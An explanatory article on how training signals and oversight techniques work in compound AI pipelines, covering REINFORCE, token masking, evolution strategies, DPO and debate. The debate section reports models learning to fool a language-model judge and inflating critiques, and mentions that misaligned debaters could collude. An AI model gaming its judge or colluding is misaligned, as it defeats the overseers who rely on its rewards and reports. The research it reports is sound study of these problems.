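# Overseeing AI pipelines that gradients cannot pass through

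## Compound pipelines, gradients and oversight

A compound pipeline does a task through several interacting components, such as language models, search engines, code interpreters or other programs. An oversight technique is any method people use to shape, inspect or check what an AI system does, during training or in use. Researchers developed many of these techniques on single neural networks, where gradients link an error in the output to every adjustable number inside. Gradients cannot pass from end to end through a pipeline that consults a search engine halfway. Whether an oversight technique still works there depends on what that technique needs. The natural worry that oversight breaks down in such pipelines also combines several obstacles that have little to do with one another.

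In a 2024 post on the Berkeley AI Research blog, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues defined "compound AI systems" as those that use several interacting components, and argued that such systems were producing more and more of the field's best results. Their examples included AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and then filtered them, and AlphaGeometry, which paired a language model with a symbolic solver. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to tune these systems, notes that people use "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" more or less interchangeably. It proposes describing them all as directed graphs in which each node turns an input X into an output Y = f(X; Θ). The settings Θ include numbers, such as a model's weights, and text, such as its prompt. Each possible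 connection between nodes is switched on or off depending on what has happened so far, so the same pipeline can take a different route for every question.

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the code around it that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes a cycle in which this code sends the model the user's request, then feeds back the results of each action so that the model can continue. Many engineers call the same code a harness, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the two words as synonyms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the code that drives the cycle and "scaffold" for the extra software that supplies tools, memory and the like. The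 distinction rarely matters for oversight, since both are ordinary code that the developer can read, change and log.

### A literature-review agent

Suppose a user asks an agent that writes literature reviews whether cash payments raise vaccination rates. The agent's planner, a language model whose weights the developer holds, writes queries for a commercial search engine. It reads the results, then writes and runs a short Python script to average the effects that the trials reported. It passes notes to the writer, a stronger language model owned by another company. The developer can reach the writer only through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text. The writer produces the report, and a person reads it and scores it out of ten.

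Real research agents have a similar structure. The minimal agent in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) has three actions (search, fetch a page, stop) and then writes its report from the pages it collected. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) divides the work further, among an orchestrator that issues tasks, readers that extract information, an aggregator that combines it, and a separate writer.

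### Gradients and rewards

A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss measures how wrong the output is. The derivative of the loss with respect to one weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and the gradient is the collection of these derivatives for all the weights. Training changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds the gradient efficiently by working backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, and multiplying derivatives along the way. For example, if a small change in a weight moves the next layer's value three times as far, and a change in that value moves the loss twice as far, the weight's derivative is six. If any stage along a path has no usable derivative, nothing upstream of it receives a signal along that path. An end-to-end gradient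 is the derivative of a measure of the final result with respect to every adjustable part of the system, so a pipeline has one only if every stage has a usable derivative.

Training on marks out of ten requires a different method, reinforcement learning. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. In the literature-review agent, the policy is the planner. The reward is the number that scores the outcome, here the reader's mark. A run is one complete execution of the pipeline on a task, including all its model outputs, tool calls and tool results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models from human judgement, calls this a trajectory, the usual term in the field.

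A raw mark is hard to use because a six may be excellent on an obscure question and poor on an easy one. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, the reward they expected, and call the difference the advantage. In one recipe from Lambert's book, the policy attempts the same question several times, and the baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the others. Suppose four runs earn 8, 5, 4 and 6. The run that earned 8 has a baseline of 5 and an advantage of +3, so training makes the planner's words in that run more probable. The run that earned 4 has a baseline of about 6.3 and an advantage of about −2.3, so its words become less probable. Human marks are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict them and score most of the runs.

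### Four obstacles

"You can't backpropagate through it" is a common complaint about pipelines, and it can mean at least four things.

The step may have no useful derivative. When the planner writes a query, its weights determine a probability for each possible next word, and those probabilities vary smoothly. The software then picks one word. A tiny change to a weight almost always leaves the query identical, but occasionally it changes a word. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined where the word changes, so it can't guide training. Running the planner's script raises the same difficulty, because there is no halfway point between two pieces of program text. The difficulty doesn't apply to all programs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) covers programs that a computer can differentiate automatically, including ones with loops and branches. A script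 that averages trial results may well have a derivative with respect to the results, but it has none with respect to its own text.

In other cases, the derivative exists but the developer cannot get it. The writer is a neural network, so its owner could calculate how the probability of each word in the report depends on the numbers that encode the planner's notes, but the API returns only text. This restriction is commercial, and a different contract or a switch to a model with public weights would remove it. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked under the same restriction in *How to Train Your Advisor*. They trained small open-weight models to write advice for GPT and Gemini models behind an API, with a reward computed from the larger model's final output. An advisor trained alongside GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on a tax-calculation benchmark from 67.2% to 85.6%. They used cheaper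 models in training because a typical run would have needed about 32,000 calls to a frontier model, which they estimated would cost thousands of dollars. In the literature-review agent, gradients from the writer would still not reach the planner's weights, because the notes are words that the planner sampled and gradients cannot pass through that sampling step.

Gradients can pass through some random steps, although people often blame randomness for the missing derivative. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) shows when this is possible. Suppose a step draws a random number z from a fixed distribution and outputs μ + σz, where μ and σ are adjustable. Once z is drawn, the output changes smoothly with μ, at a slope of one, so backpropagation can pass through the step. The method fails if the output then goes through a discontinuous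 function, such as a step function. Removing the randomness from a discrete choice doesn't make it differentiable either. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) points out that a text generator's output is non-differentiable whether the software samples each word or always picks the most likely one. For an overseer, the problem with randomness is that results may not be repeatable, so a question that produced a good report on Monday may produce a worse one on Tuesday.

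The last obstacle is that some of an agent's effects on the outside world cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which is the information it has accumulated, and the external environment. The scaffold can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but whether the environment can be restored depends on the action. Fetching a web page leaves it unchanged and creating a file has an exact inverse, but a sent email can only be followed by a correction, and a settled payment does not allow even a correction. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for undoing agents' actions and describes the problem with rewinding only local state. A developer can checkpoint local files and processes, but a remote service may offer no snapshot or undo, so a restored local report disagrees with a remote database that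 still holds the agent's changes. For each supported remote operation, the system therefore records another operation that reverses it.

Researchers disagree about what counts as undoing an action. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outside party who has seen or acted on the change. By that standard, content that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders belongs in the least recoverable of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Zhai and colleagues are more lenient and treat an email as something a correction can fix. The stricter standard is safer for oversight because a recipient may act before the correction arrives. The literature-review agent mostly reads, so the issue rarely comes up unless the agent can send email.

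These obstacles turn up in different combinations at different steps:

| Step | No useful derivative | Derivative withheld | Random | Outside change that cannot be restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner writes a query | Yes, at the choice of words | No | Usually | No |
| Search engine returns a list | Yes | Perhaps, inside its ranking model | Sometimes | No |
| Script runs in a sandbox | Yes, with respect to its text | No | Only if the script draws random numbers | No, given a saved copy of the files |
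| Writer produces the report | Yes, at the choice of words | Yes, inside the network | Usually | No |
| Agent emails a trial's author | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The columns are separate because a step that blocks gradients may still be repeatable, as the script's row shows. No gradient passes through that step, but a developer can restore the files and rerun it as often as needed to see what a different script would have produced. The developer can't do the same with the email, because it can't be unsent.

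### The gap inside a single chatbot

Zaharia and colleagues contrasted pipelines with single models, which developers can optimise end to end because every part is differentiable. That is true of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. The model outputs probabilities, and the loss compares them with the word that comes next. The model samples nothing, so backpropagation can compute gradients through every step.

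The derivative is also missing when the same model writes an answer itself and a person marks it, even though no search engine or second model is involved. As with the planner's query, the weights affect the mark only through sampled words. *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this single-model case and extends it to layers of language models that send one another messages. It trains both with the score-function estimator, which estimates a gradient from sampled runs and their rewards. This works because the average reward over many runs varies smoothly with the weights, even though the words of any one run do not. Replacing the person with a reward model doesn't restore the derivative, because the reward model is differentiable inside but its input is still the finished text.

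If oversight depended on end-to-end gradients, developers would lose it whenever they trained a single chatbot on human ratings, even one without tools, because that training already lacks an unbroken chain of derivatives from the rating back to the model's weights. A pipeline makes this problem worse by adding more sampled steps between a weight and the score, another company's model in the middle, and tools that act on the world.

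### Access levels and survival

An overseer's options for working with a component depend on their access to it. The kinds of access that matter most are to outputs, output probabilities (the probability the model gave to each word), activations (the model's internal numerical state while it processes text) and gradients. The developer of the literature-review agent has all four for the planner but only outputs for the writer. An outside auditor may have only outputs for both.

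Auditors usually classify access to an AI system by colour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access as adding limited internal information, and white-box access as full access to the system. Grey-box access is loosely defined. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes fine-tuning on custom data in it, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or its close equivalent. Naming the quantity that a technique needs is clearer than using these labels.

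Even output probabilities are not always available. In July 2025, Microsoft listed them as unsupported on its service for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message indicating that the GPT-5 series doesn't support them either, but a user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them with reasoning switched off.

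Casper and colleagues also note that black-box access hides which subsystems are at work, so an auditor cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it. The writer in the example may itself be a compound pipeline, and its customer could not tell. Casper and colleagues distinguish a further kind of access, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data and other information about a system's development and deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes logs in this category. A pipeline's own developer can log every query, tool result and note, because the scaffold handles them all.

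An oversight technique can survive the move from a single model to a compound pipeline in three senses. It works unchanged if the overseer can apply it to the pipeline just as to a single model, as when a person marks the final report. It works inside one component if it needs something that only some components provide. For example, the developer can differentiate the planner's word probabilities exactly with respect to the planner's weights, but this calculation covers only the planner. It needs a substitute if the quantity it relies on cannot be computed in the pipeline. Most clearly, the reader's mark cannot be backpropagated through the search engine, so the developer has to use an estimate from many runs instead.

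## How a training signal gets past a step with no gradient

The developer of the literature-review agent wants to use the reader's marks to improve the planner, but gradients cannot pass from a mark back through the search engine. Lee and colleagues hold that pipelines of non-differentiable components "require novel optimization methods", but for training a model's weights, a method from 1992 is enough. The score-function estimator, often called REINFORCE, differentiates only the probabilities that the planner gave to its own words, so it needs no derivative of the search engine.

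### Deriving the estimator

Suppose the agent searches once. The planner writes a query a with probability π(a; θ), where θ stands for the planner's weights. The search engine returns results o with probability T(o | a), the writer turns them into a report y with probability W(y | o), and the reader gives the report a mark R(y). The probability of the whole run is the product of the three:

π(a; θ) × T(o | a) × W(y | o)

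Training should raise the expected mark J(θ), which is the sum, over every possible run, of the run's probability times its mark. Only the first factor contains θ. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, this gives:

∇J = sum over runs of ∇π(a; θ) × T(o | a) × W(y | o) × R(y)

Nobody can add this up directly, because there are far too many possible runs and the developer doesn't know T. But the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π equals π × ∇log π. Substituting this puts the full probability of the run back into every term, and the sum becomes an average over runs:

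∇J = expected value of R(y) × ∇log π(a; θ)

The developer can estimate that average by running the pipeline many times. For each run, they multiply the mark by the gradient of the log-probability of the query the planner wrote, then they average these products across runs. If the planner acts several times in a run, ∇log π becomes a sum over everything it wrote.

The search engine's term has dropped out because changing the planner's weights changes which query it is likely to write, but not what the engine returns for a given query. The engine still affects training through the marks. Schulman and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't need to know the probabilities of such a step. The same is true of the writer, so it doesn't matter that another company owns it. The mark doesn't need a derivative either, since it enters the formula only as a number, so it can jump from six to seven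 with nothing in between.

This works only if neither the tool nor the writer contains the weights being trained. If the planner and the writer were the same model, or if the planner could call a copy of itself as a tool, W or T would depend on θ and the developer would have to keep that term.

The estimator needs the planner's output probabilities in a form that the developer can differentiate. Schulman and colleagues show that standard software can compute the gradient if the developer multiplies the log-probability by the mark, treats the mark as a constant, and backpropagates through the planner only. A list of probabilities from an API would not be enough to train the writer in the same way, because the customer doesn't hold the writer's weights and so can't differentiate the probabilities with respect to them.

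Many trainers also reuse runs from a slightly older copy of the model. *PiCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, gives the objective for one popular method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective multiplies the advantage by a ratio, which is each word's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones. It clips that ratio to limit how much one batch of runs can change the model. The developer therefore needs two probabilities for every word the planner wrote.

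### What one run is worth

A small example shows how noisy the estimate is. A planner chooses to search with probability 0.6. The report succeeds, for a reward of 1, with probability 0.7 if the planner searched and 0.4 if it didn't. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58.

Let the adjustable number be the log-odds of searching, log(0.6/0.4). The probability p of searching rises with the log-odds at a rate of p(1 − p), which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each unit of probability moved from not searching to searching is worth 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the true gradient is 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072.

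The developer doesn't know those success rates and sees only individual runs. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.4 when the planner searches and −p = −0.6 when it doesn't. Multiplying by the reward, or by the reward minus a baseline of 0.58, gives four possible estimates:

| Run | Probability | Estimate | Estimate with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, succeeds | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.168 |
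| Searches, fails | 0.18 | 0 | −0.232 |
| Doesn't search, succeeds | 0.16 | −0.6 | −0.252 |
| Doesn't search, fails | 0.24 | 0 | 0.348 |

The probability-weighted average of each column is exactly 0.072, so neither estimate has any bias, or systematic error. The baseline adds no bias because the derivative it multiplies has an average of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

No single run's estimate is close to the true gradient, though. The standard deviation of the estimates is about 0.35 without the baseline, almost five times the gradient itself, and about 0.24 with it. Averaging reduces the standard error only by the square root of the number of runs, so the developer needs about 2,300 runs to bring it down to a tenth of the gradient, or 1,070 with the baseline.

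Estimating a slope this way takes a lot of computation when runs are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to divide credit among an agent's steps, cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per run. At that length, measuring one slope with 1,070 runs would take about 140 million tokens. An agent that sends emails would also send them in every run, unless the developer replaced the mail server with a fake one.

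Training rarely needs such precision, because the errors of successive updates partly cancel. In *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-weight model to solve mathematics problems using a local search tool and a Python sandbox. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question and scales each attempt's advantage by the spread of their rewards. The signal got past both tools, and accuracy on held-out problems rose from 49% to 91% in 16 updates, each on a batch of 64 problems. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to work within the agent's format, since before training it scored only 9% on a set of grade-school problems but 57% on a harder set.

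### Masking the tool's text

The planner's context contains both the text it wrote and the text that the search engine returned. A language model can assign a probability to any token in its context, so training software can compute ∇log π for the search results as easily as for the query. Doing so is a mistake because the results contribute log T to the derivation, and the gradient of log T is zero. Replacing log T with the planner's log-probability for the results adds a term that the formula doesn't contain.

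Developers prevent this with a mask, a list that marks each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from outside. The loss counts only the tokens marked 1. Without the mask, a successful run would train the planner to predict the web pages it read, and a failed run would train it to assign them lower probability. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains that without masking, the model would learn to generate external content instead of learning when and how to search. In a pipeline, text from other models should also be marked 0, including any comments the writer sends back to the planner.

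*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls the unmasked version "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning" and warns that the rule is easy to get wrong in code. It recommends building the mask piece by piece during the run, then checking that it is as long as the token list, contains only zeros and ones, and has at least one 1. These checks are useful but weak, because a mask shifted by one token would pass all three. Printing the text the mask lets through would expose the shift.

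Masked text stays in the context, so the planner still reads the search results. The gradient for what it writes next passes through its processing of those results, so it can learn to use them well. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents but trains on the evidence the model writes after reading them, because the model chose those words.

### Softened choices and imitation tools

Another approach is to replace the step with an approximation that has a derivative. A continuous relaxation replaces a discrete choice with a blend of the options, so that small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output. Between two models with open weights, for example, the first could pass on a weighted average of the vectors for several words instead of a single word. The method works only where every later component on the path accepts blended input and lets gradients through. It fails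 with a commercial search engine, which can't accept a blend of queries.

A relaxation also introduces bias, because the developer trains a pipeline that blends and then deploys one that chooses. Making the blend sharper reduces this mismatch but creates another problem, which *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analyses for simulated friction and collisions. For example, a step might output 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, where its input is an adjustable setting plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The developer replaces the jump with a ramp 0.01 wide. When the setting is at the threshold, about one draw in 250 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 100, and every other draw gives a slope of zero. The slopes average 0.4, which is the correct gradient. But a batch of 50 draws misses the ramp about four times out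 of five, and the developer then sees a gradient of exactly zero with no visible noise. Suh and colleagues use the term "empirical bias" for an estimate that is correct on average but looks precise and is wrong in any batch of realistic size.

A developer can instead train a neural network to imitate the tool and backpropagate through the imitation. This requires only a record of the tool's inputs and outputs, which the scaffold already has. The resulting gradients may be much less noisy, but they are gradients of the imitation rather than the tool. A planner trained on them could learn queries that exploit the imitation's mistakes and don't work on the real search engine. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots. It uses "unbiased" to mean unbiased for the objective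 inside the simulator, and treats errors in carrying the result over to the real world as a separate matter. Zhang likewise treats runs inside a learned model of the environment as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations.

Imitating the search engine doesn't remove the need for a relaxation either, because the planner still has to choose words. An imitation is more clearly useful in place of tools with lasting effects. For example, the agent can practise on a simulated inbox while the developer trains it with the ordinary score-function estimator.

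### Perturbing the weights

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation altogether. The developer makes N copies of the model, adds a different set of small random numbers to the weights of each, runs every copy through the whole pipeline and records its reward. The update moves the weights towards the changes that scored well:

new θ = θ + (α / N) × sum of (standardised reward × random change)

Here α sets the step size. The developer only needs to be able to change the weights and run the resulting model, without output probabilities, gradients or a mask. The method can therefore train the planner but not a writer accessed through someone else's API.

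It is also biased, because it optimises the average reward in a neighbourhood of the current weights rather than the reward at those weights. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the leading term of the difference as σ²/2 times the total curvature of the reward, where σ is the size of the perturbations. A smaller σ reduces the bias but increases the noise. In the worked case above, perturbing the log-odds with σ = 1 gives an average estimate of about 0.060 instead of 0.072. Even with the baseline, it takes about 4,700 runs to reach the same standard error that the score-function estimator reaches in 1,070.

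That example has one decision and one adjustable number, but the method can also train models with billions of weights, which most researchers until recently assumed was hopeless. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to train all the weights of models with up to eight billion of them, with only 30 perturbed copies per update. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a three-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 10% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%.

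Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and found a smaller margin on Countdown, with 75% to 79% for evolution strategies and 74.5% for GRPO. After training on four tasks in turn, evolution strategies had moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO had. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.7 points under evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues attribute the large movement mostly to a random walk, because most directions in weight space barely affect the task and so the reward does not correct drift along them. Drift that leaves the task reward unchanged could still disturb behaviour instilled by earlier safety training, and a developer would have to test for that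 separately.

In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiment with tool-using agents, evolution strategies matched GRPO's accuracy on a single 24-gigabyte GPU, while GRPO needed eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. But evolution strategies took an estimated 481 GPU-hours to reach their best result, against 79 for GRPO. Perturbing a random quarter of the weights at a time recovered 92% of GRPO's improvement in the same number of updates, compared with 67% for standard evolution strategies.

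Zheng and colleagues argue that evolution strategies should gain ground as runs get longer. The score-function estimator adds up one noisy term per action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. An evolution strategy makes one random change for the whole run. The argument assumes that no single action has much influence on the result, which is doubtful for an agent that fails because of one bad query. Their experiment had a four-billion-weight model fill in Sudoku grids one cell per turn, with a reward only at the end:

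| Blank cells | PPO | Best GRPO run | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 56.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 0% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

The ranking of the methods changes in line with the argument, but each test set had only 32 puzzles, so the lead at 15 blanks is four puzzles. Training on puzzles with 15 blanks took 9.4 hours with the evolution strategy and 19 hours with GRPO on the same four GPUs. The results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues partly because Zheng and colleagues compared the methods at similar amounts of computation, whereas Wang and colleagues let each method run until its best checkpoint.

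Handling thousands of full-sized perturbations also takes substantial computing resources, which *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces. Its method, EGGROLL, builds each perturbation of a weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, so it needs far fewer random numbers. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates how much variance this shortcut adds. For a matrix of m by n weights and perturbations of rank r (the width of the thin matrices), the variance factor is normally mn + 1, and the shortcut increases it by 2(m + n + 1)/r. With m = n = 4,096 and r = 1, the increase is about 0.1%, while each perturbation needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The shortcut also adds some bias, in proportion to σ²/r.

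The four routes compare as follows:

| Method | Bias | Variance | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | None with fresh runs | High, and tends to grow with the number of actions | Differentiable output probabilities of the trained model |
| Continuous relaxation | Yes, more with softer blends | Low for soft blends, high for sharp ones | Gradients through every later component on the path |
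| Learned imitation of a tool | Yes, wherever the imitation is wrong | Often low | Records of the tool's inputs and outputs, and a relaxation if the input is text |
| Evolution strategies | Some, more with larger perturbations | High, but with no added term for each action | The ability to change the weights and run the model |

If the developer can't change a component's weights at all, as with the writer, they can still adjust its prompt.

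### When a true gradient is the worse guide

So far we have assumed that lacking an end-to-end gradient is a disadvantage. Robotics researchers have checked how large a disadvantage it is by building simulators that are differentiable throughout and comparing the exact gradient with an estimate from sampled rewards.

The exact gradient can be nearly useless over long runs, because backpropagation multiplies one derivative per time step. If each step magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.1, then 100 steps magnify it almost 14,000 times. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured this in a simulated walking robot. The average loss changed smoothly with the policy's weights, but the variance of the exact gradients grew exponentially with the length of the run. They concluded that a black-box method can give a better estimate of the same gradient. Cutting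 the chain of derivatives doesn't solve the problem. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) finds that full gradients explode in chaotic systems over long horizons, while gradients with the simulator's links cut become less accurate as the horizon grows.

Sudden jumps cause a different problem. In one example from Suh and colleagues, the goal is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. When all nearby throws hit the wall, changing the angle slightly doesn't make the ball go farther, so the exact gradient is zero and training stalls. If some sampled throws clear the wall, an estimate based on them shows which way to change the angle. In another task, where one block pushes another through a spring, the exact gradient worked better with a soft spring, but the sampled estimate worked better when the spring was a hundred times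 stiffer.

Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2026 and agreed that exact gradients stall at jumps, but doubted that jumps are the main difficulty in ordinary robot control. Exact gradients did better than sampled ones on a cart balancing a pole. The sampled estimate did better on a hopping robot with stiffened contacts, and neither did well alone on a four-legged robot. The best results on the hopping and four-legged robots came from mixing the two estimates at each time step, giving more weight to the less noisy one, without explicitly testing for jumps.

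Results from robotics may not carry over to language models, and exact gradients still work better on smooth, short problems. But every word a research agent chooses introduces a discontinuity, and its runs can last for dozens of turns. Even if someone built a fully differentiable search engine, its gradients could easily guide the planner less well than the scores on a few hundred finished reports.

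## What each oversight technique needs from the system

Most training-time oversight techniques do not need end-to-end gradients, although they are commonly said to assume them and so to fail in a compound pipeline. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual argument that components exchange plain text, which blocks gradients, so the standard ways of training a model on human preferences are "not directly applicable". The gradient is missing, but preference training never used it, even in a single chatbot. Other techniques do differentiate something, such as a detector's score or the probability of a word, but most of them need a gradient path through only one model.

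### Where the chain rule stops

Suppose the developer of the literature-review agent wants to know how the mark R depends on h, one of the planner's activations. The activation affects the probabilities p of the planner's next words, from which the software picks a query a. The search engine returns results o, and the writer turns them into a report y. The chain rule gives:

dR/dh = dR/dy × dy/do × do/da × da/dp × dp/dh

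The developer can compute dp/dh exactly, but da/dp is the derivative of a choice of words, which is zero or undefined, so the chain-rule product gives no useful gradient. A differentiable reward model would supply only dR/dy. Even with access to the writer's weights, the developer would still lack da/dp and do/da.

Developers can still compute derivatives within each model. Once the scaffold has logged a query from the planner, a developer can hold the query's words fixed and calculate how their probability depends on any of the planner's weights, activations or earlier text. A gradient technique therefore works when the quantity it differentiates and the quantity it changes or examines belong to the same model.

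### Training on preferences and steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts by fine-tuning a model on examples, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score that a reward model gives the fine-tuned model's answers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a penalty keeps the model's word probabilities close to what they were before reinforcement learning.

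Each part of RLHF works for the planner. The reward model scores the finished report, the score-function estimator turns that score into an update, and the penalty uses only the planner's probabilities for its own words. RLHF can't train the writer, because the developer can't change the writer's weights. If the writer tends to overstate results, RLHF can teach the planner to send more cautious notes but can't correct the tendency itself.

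Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It trains directly on pairs of outputs that people have ranked, by lowering this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred output, l is the rejected one, p is the model in training, and p₀ is a fixed reference copy. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference. At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes w about 7 times as likely and l about one-twentieth as likely, the bracket is about 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47.

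DPO needs the probability of each output that people ranked. In a pipeline, the probability that the agent produces a particular report is a sum over every query and every set of notes that could have led to it. Nobody can compute that sum, and the writer's owner withholds some of the terms.

Logging the intermediate text avoids the sum. The probability of one recorded run is a product of one factor per component, as in the derivation of the score-function estimator. The search engine and the writer stay the same during training, so their factors are equal in p and p₀ and cancel. Only the planner's probabilities for its own words remain, and the developer can differentiate those. SysDPO, proposed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, builds on the same factorisation. The ranking still applies to the whole run, so training encourages a bad query in the preferred run as much as a good one.

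A step-level reward model scores each query, note or line of reasoning separately. It needs the text of every step and some basis for judging it. It doesn't need gradients to pass between steps, because its scores enter training as plain numbers. The scaffold logs everything the planner writes, but the writer's intermediate reasoning may be unavailable because the writer's owner may return only the report.

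*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gets approximate step scores without training a separate reward model. It calculates how much each generated episode influences the model and uses the result to filter out reasoning that may have reached a correct answer by accident. The scores require gradients only from the model being trained. The method addresses reasoning with no external environment, so it doesn't show whether such scores would work for steps like web searches.

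### Debate and critique

A person can't quickly check an agent run millions of tokens long, so developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent makes such a judge harder to fool. One model solved a mathematics problem as "Alice" and then criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was correct. The experimenters averaged eight sampled verdicts, so if six favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. No gradient passed through the judge, so a judge behind an API would also work.

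Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy under debate also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

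Bob learned to fool the judge too. The blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters in which Bob insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic error. In early experiments without a length limit on critiques, accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may have kept Bob from explaining subtle mistakes.

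Other results on debate are mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already found that self-play training made judges more accurate, after earlier attempts to train debaters had failed to show a benefit. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy also rose in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, but the judge was fooled more. They note that the model in that study had nearly mastered the dataset before training began.

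In the literature-review agent, Bob could attack the finished report, and the judge's verdict could train the planner. The developer could then drop Bob at deployment, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton do. But these experiments did not involve tool use, and a judge that sees only the report can't tell whether the trials support it, so the scaffold would have to give the judge the pages the agent read. Debate also relies on both sides trying to win, but two models that are already misaligned could collude.

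### Differentiable rewards and detectors

A reward model returns one number for a whole report, but its gradient contains much more information. A developer who has the reward model's weights can calculate dR/dy, which is how the score R would change with the vector y that encodes each word. Backpropagating this gradient into the model that wrote the report would show which words to make more likely. However, backpropagation stops at dR/dy because the words were sampled, and sampling is not differentiable.

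One remedy is to treat the sampling step as differentiable. The straight-through estimator computes the score with the word actually chosen, but treats the choice as the identity function when it backpropagates, as *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) explains. This sets da/dp to 1 in the formula above. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) uses a version with a temperature that trades bias against variance.

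*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies a related idea to models that fill in masked words rather than write from left to right. Its method gives the reward model a blend of the chosen word's vector and the average of the candidates' vectors. The further apart those two vectors are, the less reliable the gradient is. Like other relaxations, these methods don't work on the agent's report, because gradients can't pass through the commercial writer.

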